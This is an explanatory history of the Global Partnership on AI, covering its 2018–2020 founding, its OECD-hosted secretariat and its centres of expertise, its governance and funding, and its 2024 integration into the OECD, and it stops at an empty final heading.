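# The GPAI Secretariat at the OECD and the 2024 Integrated Partnership

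## How GPAI was founded and why its secretariat went to the OECD, 2018 to 2020

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is an international initiative in which governments and outside experts work together on the responsible development and use of AI. Fifteen founding members launched it on 15 June 2020, after two years of diplomacy by Canada and France. It cannot make laws. Its founders wanted it to bring researchers, companies, civil society groups and officials into joint projects on topics such as data governance and the future of work.

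GPAI's secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares meetings of governments, circulates papers and keeps work going between meetings, has always been at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD is a Paris-based body of 38 member countries that produces policy analysis and non-binding standards.

One of those standards, the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, became GPAI's statement of values. The OECD's governing Council adopted it on 22 May 2019. At its core are the OECD AI Principles, which are five values for those who build and run AI systems and five recommendations to governments. As Digital Policy Alert lists them in their present form, the values call for AI that serves well-being and inclusive, sustainable growth; respects human rights, democratic values and the rule of law; is transparent and explainable; is safe, secure and robust; and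 has someone accountable for it. The Council updated the definition of an "AI system" in November 2023, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, and a ministerial meeting made larger changes on 3 May 2024, which the OECD (2024) presented as a response to general-purpose and generative AI. The OECD's current *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* states that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The revision also covers misuse and uses outside a system's intended purpose, clarifies what information developers and operators should provide, and gives more weight to misinformation and disinformation.

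GPAI could use the Principles as a membership test, without negotiating a charter of its own, because a government either adheres to them or does not, and adherence was never limited to OECD members. Forty-two countries adopted them in May 2019, when the OECD had 36 members, and by May 2024 there were 47 adherents, including the European Union. The test was looser at first. According to IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, an early applicant had to confirm that it endorsed GPAI's shared values. Formal adherence to the Recommendation is now the first of three conditions listed in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Because the Recommendation is not binding, the test covers a government's declared position but not its conduct.

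### From study group to partnership

Canada and France originally had a more independent body in mind. Canada held the presidency of the Group of Seven (G7) large industrial democracies in 2018, and France held it in 2019. On 7 June 2018, just before the Canadian summit, the two governments called for an "international study group" on AI. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ministers from both countries described a group of government experts, scientists, industry figures and civil society. They wrote that it "must be able to work independently", with "a small permanent structure" to support it. They did not specify where that structure would be based, and gave a task force until the end of the year to report on scope and governance.

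By November 2018, the study group had a model in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments. In *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2018) promised to lead the creation of an equivalent for AI. He wanted the OECD to support the new panel on innovation and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, to support it on ethics.

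The two governments announced a mandate for the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence at a G7 conference in December 2018. Under the version published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would carry out analysis "in order to guide AI policy development" and write reports and assessments at its members' request. It would also follow the work of the G20, the OECD and the United Nations and look for gaps. Its subjects would range from scientific advances and economic change to geopolitics and cultural diversity.

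The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), published on 16 May, gave more detail about the panel. Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, and Cédric O, the French digital minister, published a draft declaration with ten shared values for the panel, including human rights, transparency, bridging digital divides and protecting democratic institutions. They planned a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly meeting of experts. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest, but the United States was not on the list.

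Six days later the OECD adopted its Recommendation, and the panel's separate list of values lost much of its purpose. In June 2020 GPAI's fifteen founders issued the *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. It committed them to human rights, fundamental freedoms and shared democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI", and included no separate list of values.

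Bains and O had expected a formal launch at the Biarritz summit in August 2019, but the Global Partnership on AI got only a sentence in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August. In it, the leaders "acknowledge" the partnership, "as well as other related initiatives", and welcome the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI. The wording committed nobody to join. It shows that the panel had already become a partnership, and that the OECD had moved closer to the centre of the plan while UNESCO was no longer mentioned in the passage.

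The institutional design followed in October, when about 450 people from 24 countries met in Paris for the Global Forum on AI for Humanity. Malik Ghallab, a French roboticist who helped to organise the forum, told CNRS Le Journal in *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* that the climate panel had inspired GPAI, but that GPAI would probably work differently, with a permanent secretariat relying on an organisation like the OECD. Macron then announced that GPAI would have a secretariat at the OECD and two centres of expertise, one in Montreal and one in Paris under Inria, the French national computer science institute.

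Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019) reported that talks had so far involved mainly French and Canadian officials. Koichi Akaishi, a Japanese vice minister, said that Japan was not taking part yet because the idea was "not so clear for us", although Japan had been among the interested governments in May. Canada and Quebec had promised C$15 million for the Montreal centre before GPAI had any members.

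On 28 May 2020 the G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership, so some newspapers gave that day as the launch date. The fifteen founders formally launched it on 15 June. They were the seven G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), seven other countries (Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea) and the European Union, which was still completing its accession procedure. GPAI's membership extended beyond the OECD from the start, since it included India and Singapore.

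### Why the United States stayed out, and then joined

The Trump administration signed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019, which Pressman and Lashinsky (2019), in *Data Sheet—Trump’s Smart Move on Artificial Intelligence*, called "mostly fluffy stuff". It was more wary of a standing panel with a mandate to guide policy. The administration argued that too much attention to regulation would hamper American innovation, according to an Associated Press report that Manufacturing Business Technology ran as *US Joins International AI Panel*. Omaar (2020), in *U.S. Global Leadership on AI a Welcome Development*, wrote that American officials feared European allies would use the forum to push for aggressive regulation without clear evidence of harm.

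A second objection concerned the use of the IPCC as a model. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) says that the US administration wanted no association with the IPCC or climate change, and that American membership led to the change of name. The dislike is plausible, but "Global Partnership on AI" was already in the Biarritz text, nine months before the United States joined. If American pressure produced the new name, it did so while the United States was still negotiating as a non-member. The article also places the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, so its dates are less reliable than its account of motives.

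By May 2020 the scope of the project had changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that his side had taken great pains to establish that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The founding texts support this. In December 2018 the panel's task was to guide AI policy development. In June 2020 the founders spoke of guiding responsible development and use, and of bridging "the gap between theory and practice" through research and applied activities. The plan no longer included reports and assessments for governments, the part that had most resembled the IPCC.

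The other was China. Cédric O had told *Wired* in January 2020 that Western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model of AI that could control their populations. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020) later connected this warning with the American decision. Kratsios made a similar argument in a *Wall Street Journal* article of 27 May. In the extract published as White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its pandemic response, and he presented GPAI as a project of democratic countries. He told Bloomberg, in a story published as South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, that the administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but that this one mattered as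 a check on China's approach.

Brookings goes further than Kratsios, saying the United States wanted to shape the new body from inside and build a coalition that would isolate China. It adds that the United States supported the OECD as host, to keep GPAI close to the OECD's own AI work, and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation. These preferences fitted the American condition about scope, because GPAI could confine itself to projects if governments kept standard-setting at the OECD, where they already controlled it.

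### Democratic values and the absence of China

The founders of GPAI invoked democratic values before the American G7 presidency of 2020. Bains and O put democratic values, processes and institutions into their draft of May 2019. Macron, announcing GPAI's structure that October, said it was impossible to leave the field to private companies or "to some governments that don't share our common values". The founding statement's phrase "shared democratic values" is absent from the 2018 mandate but appears in the declaration that the G7 (2020) science ministers issued under the American presidency. The founders and the Americans disagreed far more about regulation than about China.

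The objection to this framing is that a body that presented itself as a global point of reference left out China, one of the two leading AI powers. Rules or research priorities that the other powers agree among themselves do not bind Chinese developers, and China has little reason to adopt them later. Akaishi raised a milder form of this worry before the launch, when he pointed to UNESCO as a possible alternative because its members "are all over the world". Chinese writers have since made the case more generally, including Li and Li (2024), who argued in *Can't leave China out of AI* that Beijing's role in advancing the technology was reason enough to include it in setting global norms.

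Defenders of GPAI replied first that membership was open. The founders said they looked forward to working with other interested countries, and IndiaAI described membership as open to all countries that endorsed the shared values. This was formally true, but Kratsios had just named China as the reason for the partnership, so its government could hardly take this as an invitation. The text of the Principles was not the obstacle, since the G20, which includes China, had endorsed principles drawn from them in June 2019. The values requirement has not kept out every non-democracy either. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, joined in February 2026, according to the OECD. China's absence looks more like a political choice on both sides than the result of a rule.

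Brookings offers the better reply, accepting the exclusion and defending it on the grounds that small groups of like-minded governments move faster, avoid gridlock and diluted texts, and can widen later. GPAI grew from 15 members to 29 in four years. This argument fairly describes how the OECD AI Principles spread, but it works less well for problems that need Chinese cooperation from the start, which other forums have taken up. The United Nations held a dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* identifies it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states. A month earlier, Quartz (2026) reported, the Chinese foreign minister had promoted a separate AI cooperation body open to any nation.

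### The choice of host

According to Brookings, Canada and France welcomed the legal and administrative convenience of the OECD but had envisioned an independent institution under their own leadership. A new international body needs legal standing before it can employ anyone or hold money, and its members must first agree on a treaty or some substitute for one. The OECD already had that standing, along with a headquarters in Paris and long experience in running committees of governments. Governments could also pay an international organisation more easily than a centre belonging to another state.

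On launch day, the OECD (2020) argued that hosting the secretariat would link technical work on AI with international policy-making. GPAI's projects would strengthen the evidence behind OECD analysis, and OECD policy work would inform GPAI's discussions. The OECD also said that hosting would give it a better chance to spread its standards and analysis in areas such as data governance and productivity. It would have a permanent observer's seat in GPAI's governing bodies, and its experts would join the working groups.

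It is hard to establish how far American support decided the choice of the OECD. Macron announced the OECD secretariat in October 2019, seven months before the United States joined, so it was not a last-minute concession to secure American entry. But Kratsios spoke of negotiations over the preceding year, and the United States may well have made its preference known before Macron's announcement. France and Canada also had practical reasons to choose the OECD.

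The founders agreed that the OECD would house the staff who served the governments, while the centres in Montreal and Paris would support the experts and their projects. Canada and France thus kept the substantive work close to home but gave up the independent headquarters. The OECD continued its own AI work. It had opened an online AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, and in the same year it launched ONE AI, its own network of experts. The OECD and GPAI would now have separate groups of AI experts working in parallel. On 15 June, the hosting agreement between the two organisations was still unfinished.

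## What the hosted secretariat did, and what it left to Montreal and Paris, 2020 to 2023

Canada, France and the OECD agreed in a memorandum of understanding that the OECD would host GPAI's secretariat. The memorandum was due to end in December 2023 (GPAI, 2024). Under this arrangement GPAI remained a separate body with its own members, chairs and rules.

The fullest version of those rules is GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which GPAI's Council approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Under the Terms, membership created no legally binding obligations. GPAI was to concentrate on applying AI and putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy", and to stay out of national defence. The limit on norms and policy preserved the condition on which the United States had joined.

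### Who took the decisions

All members sat on the GPAI Council, which met in two forms. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council, which admitted new members, chose themes for the experts and could establish new expertise centres. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved projects and the secretariat's budget, appointed the experts, and gave direction to the secretariat and the centres. A lead chair ran the Council for a year with help from the previous chair and the next one, and normally hosted the annual summit.

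The Council voted only when a member objected to a proposed decision. The decision then needed a two-thirds majority, or 20 governments if all 29 members in 2023 voted. A simple majority was enough to elect the next chair or to open a review of whether a member was acting consistently with the Principles. Expelling that member still took two-thirds. A single government could stop an expertise centre from entering a project collaboration that involved outside funds or other significant support.

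The experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group. They came from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations, and served three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer. Each government could nominate three, and other candidates could nominate themselves. The Terms limited the total to six experts per member, or 174 for a membership of 29. GPAI did not pay the experts. GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) set the expected commitment at six to eight hours a month, so the projects needed someone else to do much of the organising.

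Governments and experts met in the Steering Committee, which had six seats for each side. The government seats went to the three Council chairs, two other members, and one emerging or developing country. The chair of the experts' group held one expert seat, and science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations had one each. Contested decisions again needed a two-thirds majority. When all twelve participants voted, that meant eight votes, so each side needed at least two from the other to win.

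These arrangements were about a year old at most when GPAI's first hosting period ended. The rules in force in November 2021 differed on several points:

| | November 2021 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Steering Committee | Five government and six other seats | Six government and six expert seats |
| Countries applying to join | Steering Committee assessed them, Council decided | Executive Council assessed them, Ministerial Council decided |
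| Setting up working groups | Steering Committee | Executive Council, on the Steering Committee's proposal |
| Paying for the secretariat | Mainly voluntary contributions, with loaned staff accepted | Voluntary contributions in equal shares, with loaned staff accepted |

The first three changes strengthened the governments. In 2021 non-government members had a majority on the Steering Committee, which screened applicants and created working groups. A year later they had lost that majority, and a body made up only of governments had taken over both tasks.

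### The secretariat's duties

The secretariat worked for the Council and the Steering Committee. It planned their meetings, prepared documents and proposals, kept the minutes and official correspondence, and helped carry out decisions. It also ran the elections for the next chair and for the three government seats on the Steering Committee that the chairs did not fill.

A country that wanted to join wrote to the secretariat, which prepared background material for the governments but had no vote on the application. The governments considered the applicant's commitment to the shared values, its record of promoting responsible AI at home and abroad, and the strength of AI expertise in its region.

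The secretariat also drew up its own budget and reported on it, managed GPAI's communications and brand, answered enquiries, and maintained relations with other organisations. It was to provide a platform where governments and experts could exchange work between meetings. All of these duties were "subject to the availability of funding", which mattered because the office depended on voluntary payments.

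The secretariat also passed information between GPAI's projects and the OECD's AI programme, including its online AI Policy Observatory. It briefed the OECD's digital economy committee, and that committee's Working Party on AI Governance, on the direction of GPAI's projects.

The secretariat's role was to coordinate administration and procedure across GPAI, "not including any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. It could report to governments on AI policy analysis being done elsewhere, but it had no mandate to shape what GPAI's own experts concluded.

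The GPAI secretariat was confined to procedure, but other OECD staff could contribute to the substance of GPAI's work. As a permanent observer, the OECD could send its own staff to any GPAI meeting and have them "contribute substantively", for example by disputing the findings of a draft report. Each working group also had to invite the OECD to take part, so that GPAI and the OECD would not duplicate each other's work.

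Every GPAI publication also had to state that GPAI was a separate entity from the OECD and that the publication did not reflect the views of the OECD or its members. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) carries this notice and adds that the report gives the personal opinions of the experts involved, not necessarily those of GPAI or its members.

The disclaimer made sense because the experts alone were responsible for GPAI's reports. Ministers were to "welcome" and discuss the results, and no OECD committee had to clear them. The disclaimer protected the OECD's 38 member governments from conclusions they had never agreed to, and it left the experts free to write what they thought. The disadvantage was that GPAI reports reached policy-makers without any government's formal backing.

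### The two centres

The centres in Montreal and Paris planned working group meetings, supported projects, hired contractors, and managed money that governments or other donors gave to particular projects. They also ran the elections for the chair of the Multistakeholder Experts Group and for the non-government seats on the Steering Committee.

GPAI had four working groups, and each centre served two. The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) served Responsible AI and Data Governance. The Paris centre, at Inria, served Future of Work and Innovation and Commercialization. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (November 2020) shows this division, which was still in place three years later.

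Inria is a public research institute that added the GPAI centre to its other work, while CEIMIA is a non-profit created to run its centre. By March 2024, CEIMIA had 19 member organisations and a board chaired by an AI policy executive from Amazon Web Services, according to its *Activity Report*. One of its five strategic objectives was to showcase AI expertise from Quebec and the rest of Canada, and 56% of the projects it supported involved Canadian experts or organisations. This was a reasonable return for the governments funding the centre, but it meant that an office serving international working groups also had to promote Canadian expertise.

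Lowey (2020), in *Ottawa and Quebec team up with $15-million investment to advance responsible AI*, broke down the C$15 million promised to Montreal. The federal government had committed up to C$10 million over five years for the centre and GPAI together, and Quebec contributed C$5 million. Quebec had announced its grant in March 2018, before GPAI was proposed, to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one there. Canada and France called for their study group three months later.

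France paid for the Paris centre. GPAI confirmed in 2024 that each country funded its own centre directly, but gave no figure for France. Under the Terms, the secretariat's budget excluded the centres, so a member's annual contribution to GPAI paid for meetings and administration in Paris but not for research support.

### From proposal to report

The Responsible AI group's first co-chairs were Yoshua Bengio, founder of the Mila research institute in Montreal, and Raja Chatila, a French roboticist. One of the group's projects was on social media recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks the posts each user sees. The stages that the 2022 Terms set for such projects show most clearly how the work was divided.

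The experts first suggested themes for the coming year. The incoming chair drafted a list from them, the Executive Council discussed it, and ministers approved the final version. The Responsible AI group proposed the project within those themes. The Steering Committee combined it with the other groups' proposals in an annual work plan, which went to the Executive Council for approval.

At least three experts then led the project. CEIMIA arranged their meetings and could bring in contractors, outside partners and extra money. The group had to send a working draft or progress report to the Steering Committee and the Executive Council, whose members could comment. The Terms gave governments no right to rewrite the text. All the project leads had to approve the report, which had to name every expert who approved it and any outsiders who had helped. The full experts' group reviewed the report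 before it went to ministers.

The secretariat prepared the government meetings that approved the work plan at the start of this process and those that received the results at the end. The experts and CEIMIA were responsible for the research in between.

Much of the early work followed the same division. A subgroup on AI and pandemic response, set up under Responsible AI in 2020, worked on using AI against COVID-19, and CEIMIA later reported tools for pandemic resilience and a way to validate public health systems before deployment. The climate work was called RAISE (Responsible AI Strategy for the Environment). The United Kingdom gave CEIMIA C$2.1 million over three years for a database to support carbon neutrality.

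The Data Governance group studied data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. It also studied data justice, which concerns who benefits from data collection and who is harmed or left out. The United Kingdom provided C$3.3 million for work on these two subjects. Singapore provided C$1.5 million for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data together without revealing it to one another. By early 2024 the project had produced an introductory technical demonstration.

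In Paris, the Future of Work group studied how AI was changing jobs in actual workplaces. The Innovation and Commercialization group worked on AI adoption by small and medium-sized firms. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, Inma Martinez, chair of the Multistakeholder Experts Group, presented a project that helped these firms identify suitable AI tools and find local suppliers, according to the session summary in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023).

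GPAI gave more attention to generative AI in 2023. In September the two centres organised its first Innovation Workshop, in Montreal, on generative AI and on AI and the environment. Over two days, 19 GPAI experts and 59 government delegates from 18 countries jointly drew up a list of practical projects. In GPAI's usual process, governments mostly saw proposals after the experts had written them. GPAI also joined other organisations in planning a public challenge on trust in generative AI, with rounds for ideas, prototypes and pilots. In December its members chose Tokyo for a third centre, to support work on generative AI.

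By the end of March 2024, CEIMIA counted 28 projects and 50 deliverables in a portfolio that mixed GPAI work with its own. It had invested more than C$3.5 million in seed money, and partners had added over C$7.7 million. These self-reported figures are better evidence of how much the centre organised than of what changed as a result. The largest outside sums came from the United Kingdom, and a project's prospects could depend on finding a government interested enough to finance it.

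The Terms provided for a common pool of seed money that would have made projects less dependent on individual sponsors. The secretariat was to administer it, but in November 2022 the Executive Council still had to write the procedures. By October 2023, pooled funding was among the sources of project money, according to Digital Watch's summary of GPAI's presentation.

### Summits and new members

The annual summit combined a meeting of the Ministerial Council with a plenary of the experts' group. As usual, the secretariat helped the host with the ministers' meeting, and the centres helped with the experts' plenary. Montreal hosted the first summit online in December 2020, Paris hosted a hybrid one in 2021, and Tokyo hosted one in person in November 2022. CEIMIA was responsible for nine content sessions in Tokyo.

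Membership nearly doubled over the same period. India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer* reported that Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain were due to join after the Council's first meeting. The OECD's page *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* lists 25 members, including six further additions: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey had brought the total to 29 by October 2023. UNESCO, which had disappeared from the founders' plans in 2019, returned in a smaller role as an observer.

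The new members made GPAI less of a club of rich countries, although most members were still European or belonged to the OECD. Each also gave the secretariat another government to serve and, in principle, another contribution.

### Staff and money

Alan Paic was leading the secretariat at the OECD by October 2023, when he introduced GPAI at the Internet Governance Forum. The OECD does not appear to have published how many people worked for him. Governments could lend staff, and the *Financial Statements of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (2023) lists 134 people on loan to the OECD as a whole at the end of 2022, but does not show whether any of them worked for GPAI.

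The OECD vacancy notice *Junior Policy Analysts* places support for GPAI in the AI unit of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation. The notice is undated, so it is only indirect evidence of where Paic's team sat in the organisation.

The secretariat's income is also hard to trace. The OECD's 2022 accounts list two dozen special programmes with separate budgets, including small ones on steel and shipbuilding, but not GPAI. GPAI relied on voluntary contributions, which the OECD records outside its regular budget.

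Under the 2021 rules, GPAI asked members for voluntary payments of no fixed size, and members could also offer staff. From November 2022 it expected every member to pay an equal share and to commit it before the year began, unless the Executive Council granted an exception, though payment remained legally voluntary. Equal shares were simple to calculate, but they meant that Senegal was expected to pay as much as the United States. The OECD's core budget, by contrast, takes account of the size of each member's economy.

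In June 2024 GPAI put the current contribution at €54,000 per member. If all 29 members had paid in full, the secretariat would have received about €1.57 million a year. This total is calculated from the contribution rate, not taken from a published budget, and exemptions or missed payments would have reduced it. That amount could support a small team, but probably little else.

The Montreal centre's C$15 million from Canada and Quebec, spread evenly over five years, comes to C$3 million a year, or about €2 million at the exchange rates of the time. This one centre, serving two working groups, could therefore count on more public money, before any project grants, than the secretariat could expect from all its members' regular contributions.

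## Why the hosting arrangement ended and what was agreed in 2024

In the September 2024 Brookings article on GPAI's merger with the OECD's AI work, Andrew Wyckoff described the secretariat's weak finances as one of several problems. He also blamed the control that Canada and France had kept over the projects, and a mission that governments and experts understood differently. Wyckoff had led the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation for more than ten years until he retired in July 2023, according to his OECD profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff* records that he oversaw the creation of the OECD's working party on AI in that post. He knew the secretariat's difficulties at first hand, but he was not a neutral observer, because he was comparing GPAI with a programme he had helped to build.

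### Two founders, little money and a disputed mission

Wyckoff argued that two countries had in effect run all of GPAI's substantive work. Their centres organised the working groups and the experts' plenary, so other members felt little ownership of the results. He added that even the OECD had no clear channel for contributing, but this goes too far, since the 2022 Terms let OECD staff take part in any GPAI meeting and obliged the working groups to invite them. The funding arrangements support the rest of his complaint. The experts' annual report, published by GPAI in November 2023, listed 25 projects for the coming year, 12 of them new, and named Canada and France as the providers of the basic project funding. A government that wanted one of the new proposals to go ahead could "adopt" it by finding extra money.

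According to the Brookings account, one reason for this dependence was that governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. The United Kingdom and Singapore did give C$6.9 million between them for projects in Montreal, perhaps because CEIMIA is a non-profit and not a state body. To attract members, GPAI's founders had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat's income was therefore uncertain, and its staff left often. Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. The secretariat could expect at most €1.57 million from regular contributions, although his estimate is for a whole institution and GPAI's centres had their own budgets.

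The dispute about GPAI's mission went back to its origins. Wyckoff wrote that experts joined believing they would recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that GPAI should supply practical tools for implementing policies made elsewhere. Each side could cite a founding text, because the 2018 mandate promised to guide policy development and that promise was gone by 2020. According to Wyckoff, the dispute left GPAI with frustrated experts, few useful outputs and little public visibility. Even governments described GPAI inconsistently. In July 2024 the Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) praised it as an initiative for cooperation and "policy coordination", although the Terms steered it away from policy.

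### The OECD's definition of AI

Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts in ONE AI were helping to produce work that governments could use directly. Wyckoff listed a scheme for classifying AI systems, a project to define and track AI incidents, a collection of tools for problems such as biased training data, and a definition of AI.

The definition of AI had the clearest uptake. The 2019 version covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The OECD adopted a new version on 8 November 2023, on a proposal from its digital economy committee. CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the new wording, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs now include content, so the definition covers software that writes text or makes images. The objectives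 may be explicit or implicit, so it also covers systems whose goals nobody has stated. CR-online expected the European Union to use the text in its AI legislation, and the definition in the EU's 2024 AI Act is nearly identical.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPAI, because its members had told it not to write high-level norms such as a shared legal definition. But the example explains why an expert who wanted to influence policy might have preferred to spend time on ONE AI.

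### The experts' own account

GPAI's experts gave a much more favourable account. Their annual report counted 18 projects delivered in 2023, and Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts' group, described the group in GPAI's report as a source of "real solutions for real problems beyond policy". She wrote that it had responded quickly to generative AI. At the request of American officials, the group turned from its planned work to the new technology, and on 15 May 2023 it held a "town hall" where governments and experts discussed the risks. Days later, at their Hiroshima meeting, the G7 leaders called on GPAI to run practical projects on advanced AI. Martinez also wrote that some of the experts' advice had entered executive orders and AI directives, but she gave no examples.

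This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody noticed GPAI, but a weaker one to the charge that its work was of little use, because a count of projects measures activity rather than usefulness. Martinez's phrase "beyond policy" also suggests that by 2023 the head of the experts' group had accepted the practical role governments wanted, even if some of her colleagues had joined for other reasons.

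CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, described its support for GPAI's transition in a section of its *Rapport d'activités 2024-2025* (2025) and did not present the integration as a defeat. Wyckoff credited GPAI with nearly doubling its membership, to include countries such as Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, and called this expansion an impressive diplomatic achievement at a time when international cooperation was under strain.

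### The negotiation

The hosting memorandum was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members negotiated a successor during that year but failed to agree, according to the concept note that GPAI's Executive Council approved on 26 June 2024. The note gives no reason for the failure. Members then supported a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, while they looked for a lasting arrangement.

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 13 December 2023, as Japan finished its year as lead chair and India prepared to take over. In the unanimous *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they made farming a new priority, backed India's plan to widen access to computing power, data and software, and promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". They did not mention the expiring memorandum. They restated their commitment to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, but otherwise named the OECD only in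 a list of organisations whose work GPAI should avoid duplicating, along with the G20, the G7 and UNESCO.

They left that problem to a small working group, which India's incoming chairmanship had to bring to a result within six months. Eighteen interested members joined it at first, and it met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it put two options to the Executive Council:

- keep GPAI's governance as it was, with a secretariat outside the OECD
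- create a joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name.

The Executive Council chose the joint body the same day. It asked the working group to preserve GPAI's identity and brand, include a wide range of countries, make sure the operation served its members, and keep the experts and centres involved. The first option would have better fitted the ministers' promise of independence, but GPAI would have needed a new host in less than four months, with the legal standing to employ staff and hold money. GPAI was already struggling to pay for its existing secretariat.

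Three public explanations were more diplomatic than Wyckoff's and did not mention control by two founders. The concept note cites lower costs and less duplication. OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* points to the growing number of AI initiatives worldwide, which might overlap or contradict one another. A later post on the OECD's AI website, *Advancing human-centric AI*, describes the two organisations as "aligned in purpose, but not yet integrated".

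Members had only weeks to agree on a text before the extended hosting arrangement expired on 30 June. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on condition that it clarify the role of the centres. One member, which GPAI did not name, then asked for clearer wording on the equal standing of members and on who would oversee the budget. These points mattered most to the governments outside the OECD, which were about to join a body run under OECD rules. The Executive Council cleared the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to comment, with silence counting as approval.

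India announced the result at a special summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July. Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024) reported that members had reached consensus "after extensive discussions and deliberations". NICT's *Participation in GPAI Mid-year Summit and Global IndiaAI Summit 2024* (2024) describes a summit held after the agreement on integration, which fits the dates better. The ministers were largely announcing terms that their officials had settled in June. In their declaration (GPAI, 2024), they recalled their earlier promise of a "unique and independent identity" and, three paragraphs later, announced the integrated partnership with the OECD.

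The agreement is political and creates no treaty obligations. EU member states approved the declaration and the concept note only on 26 July, as "non-binding instruments", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2024). The OECD still refers readers to the concept note for the partnership's full rules.

### What changed

| | Hosted secretariat, 2022 rules | Integrated partnership, 2024 terms |
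|---|---|---|
| Contested decisions | Usually a two-thirds vote | Consensus |
| Legal position | Separate entity hosted by the OECD | Operates under OECD rules |
| Publications | GPAI reports with a notice that they do not reflect OECD views | Reports approved by governments, with GPAI and OECD logos |
| Regular funding | €54,000 from each member | OECD core budget, plus €20,000 a year from members that do not pay into it |
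| Secretariat's part in reports | Administration only | Drafts them in consultation with experts |
| Experts | Multistakeholder Experts Group, with three-year terms | One community merged with ONE AI, with no time limits |
| Steering body | Governments and experts with equal votes | Governments and others, with no decision powers |

The most far-reaching change was to the secretariat's role. Under the old rules, experts wrote a report and governments could comment on it. Under the procedure set out by GPAI, the secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then to the Plenary, the assembly of government delegates. It then writes the full text in consultation with the experts and returns it to the Plenary, which can ask for changes or approve the report for publication. The experts can still propose subjects and supply the evidence, but they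 no longer make the final decision on what is published under GPAI's name.

In exchange, the experts' work can carry the authority of governments. Wyckoff expected the new structure to give GPAI's findings a direct route into OECD policy recommendations, which the old disclaimer had ruled out. Experts gained a better way to influence national policy but lost some freedom to publish findings that governments disliked, so whether they are better off depends on which they valued more.

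Non-government participants lost the votes they had held on GPAI's Steering Committee. Under the new terms, business, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and the co-chairs of the expert groups can speak in the Plenary as observers. They also sit on the Steering Group, which may meet monthly to prepare proposals but does not make decisions.

Consensus suits an organisation whose reports carry governments' names, because no member has to endorse a text it opposes. It can also slow decisions, since a single government can hold one up, whereas 20 of GPAI's 29 members could previously outvote the other nine. Admitting new countries also requires consensus, so enlargement became procedurally harder just as the ministers called on more countries to join.

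The new arrangement funded the secretariat from the OECD's regular income instead of from payments that members could withhold. OECD countries in GPAI no longer owed a separate contribution, and the others paid €34,000 less than before. If all six countries outside the OECD paid the initial fee, they would contribute €120,000 a year, so nearly all the money had to come from the core budget. Governments could add voluntary payments for particular projects, and the country chairing the ministerial Council would normally pay for its meeting. The concept note does not give the secretariat's total budget, so it does not show whether the office would have more to spend or only a steadier income.

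### Forty-four countries on an "equal footing"

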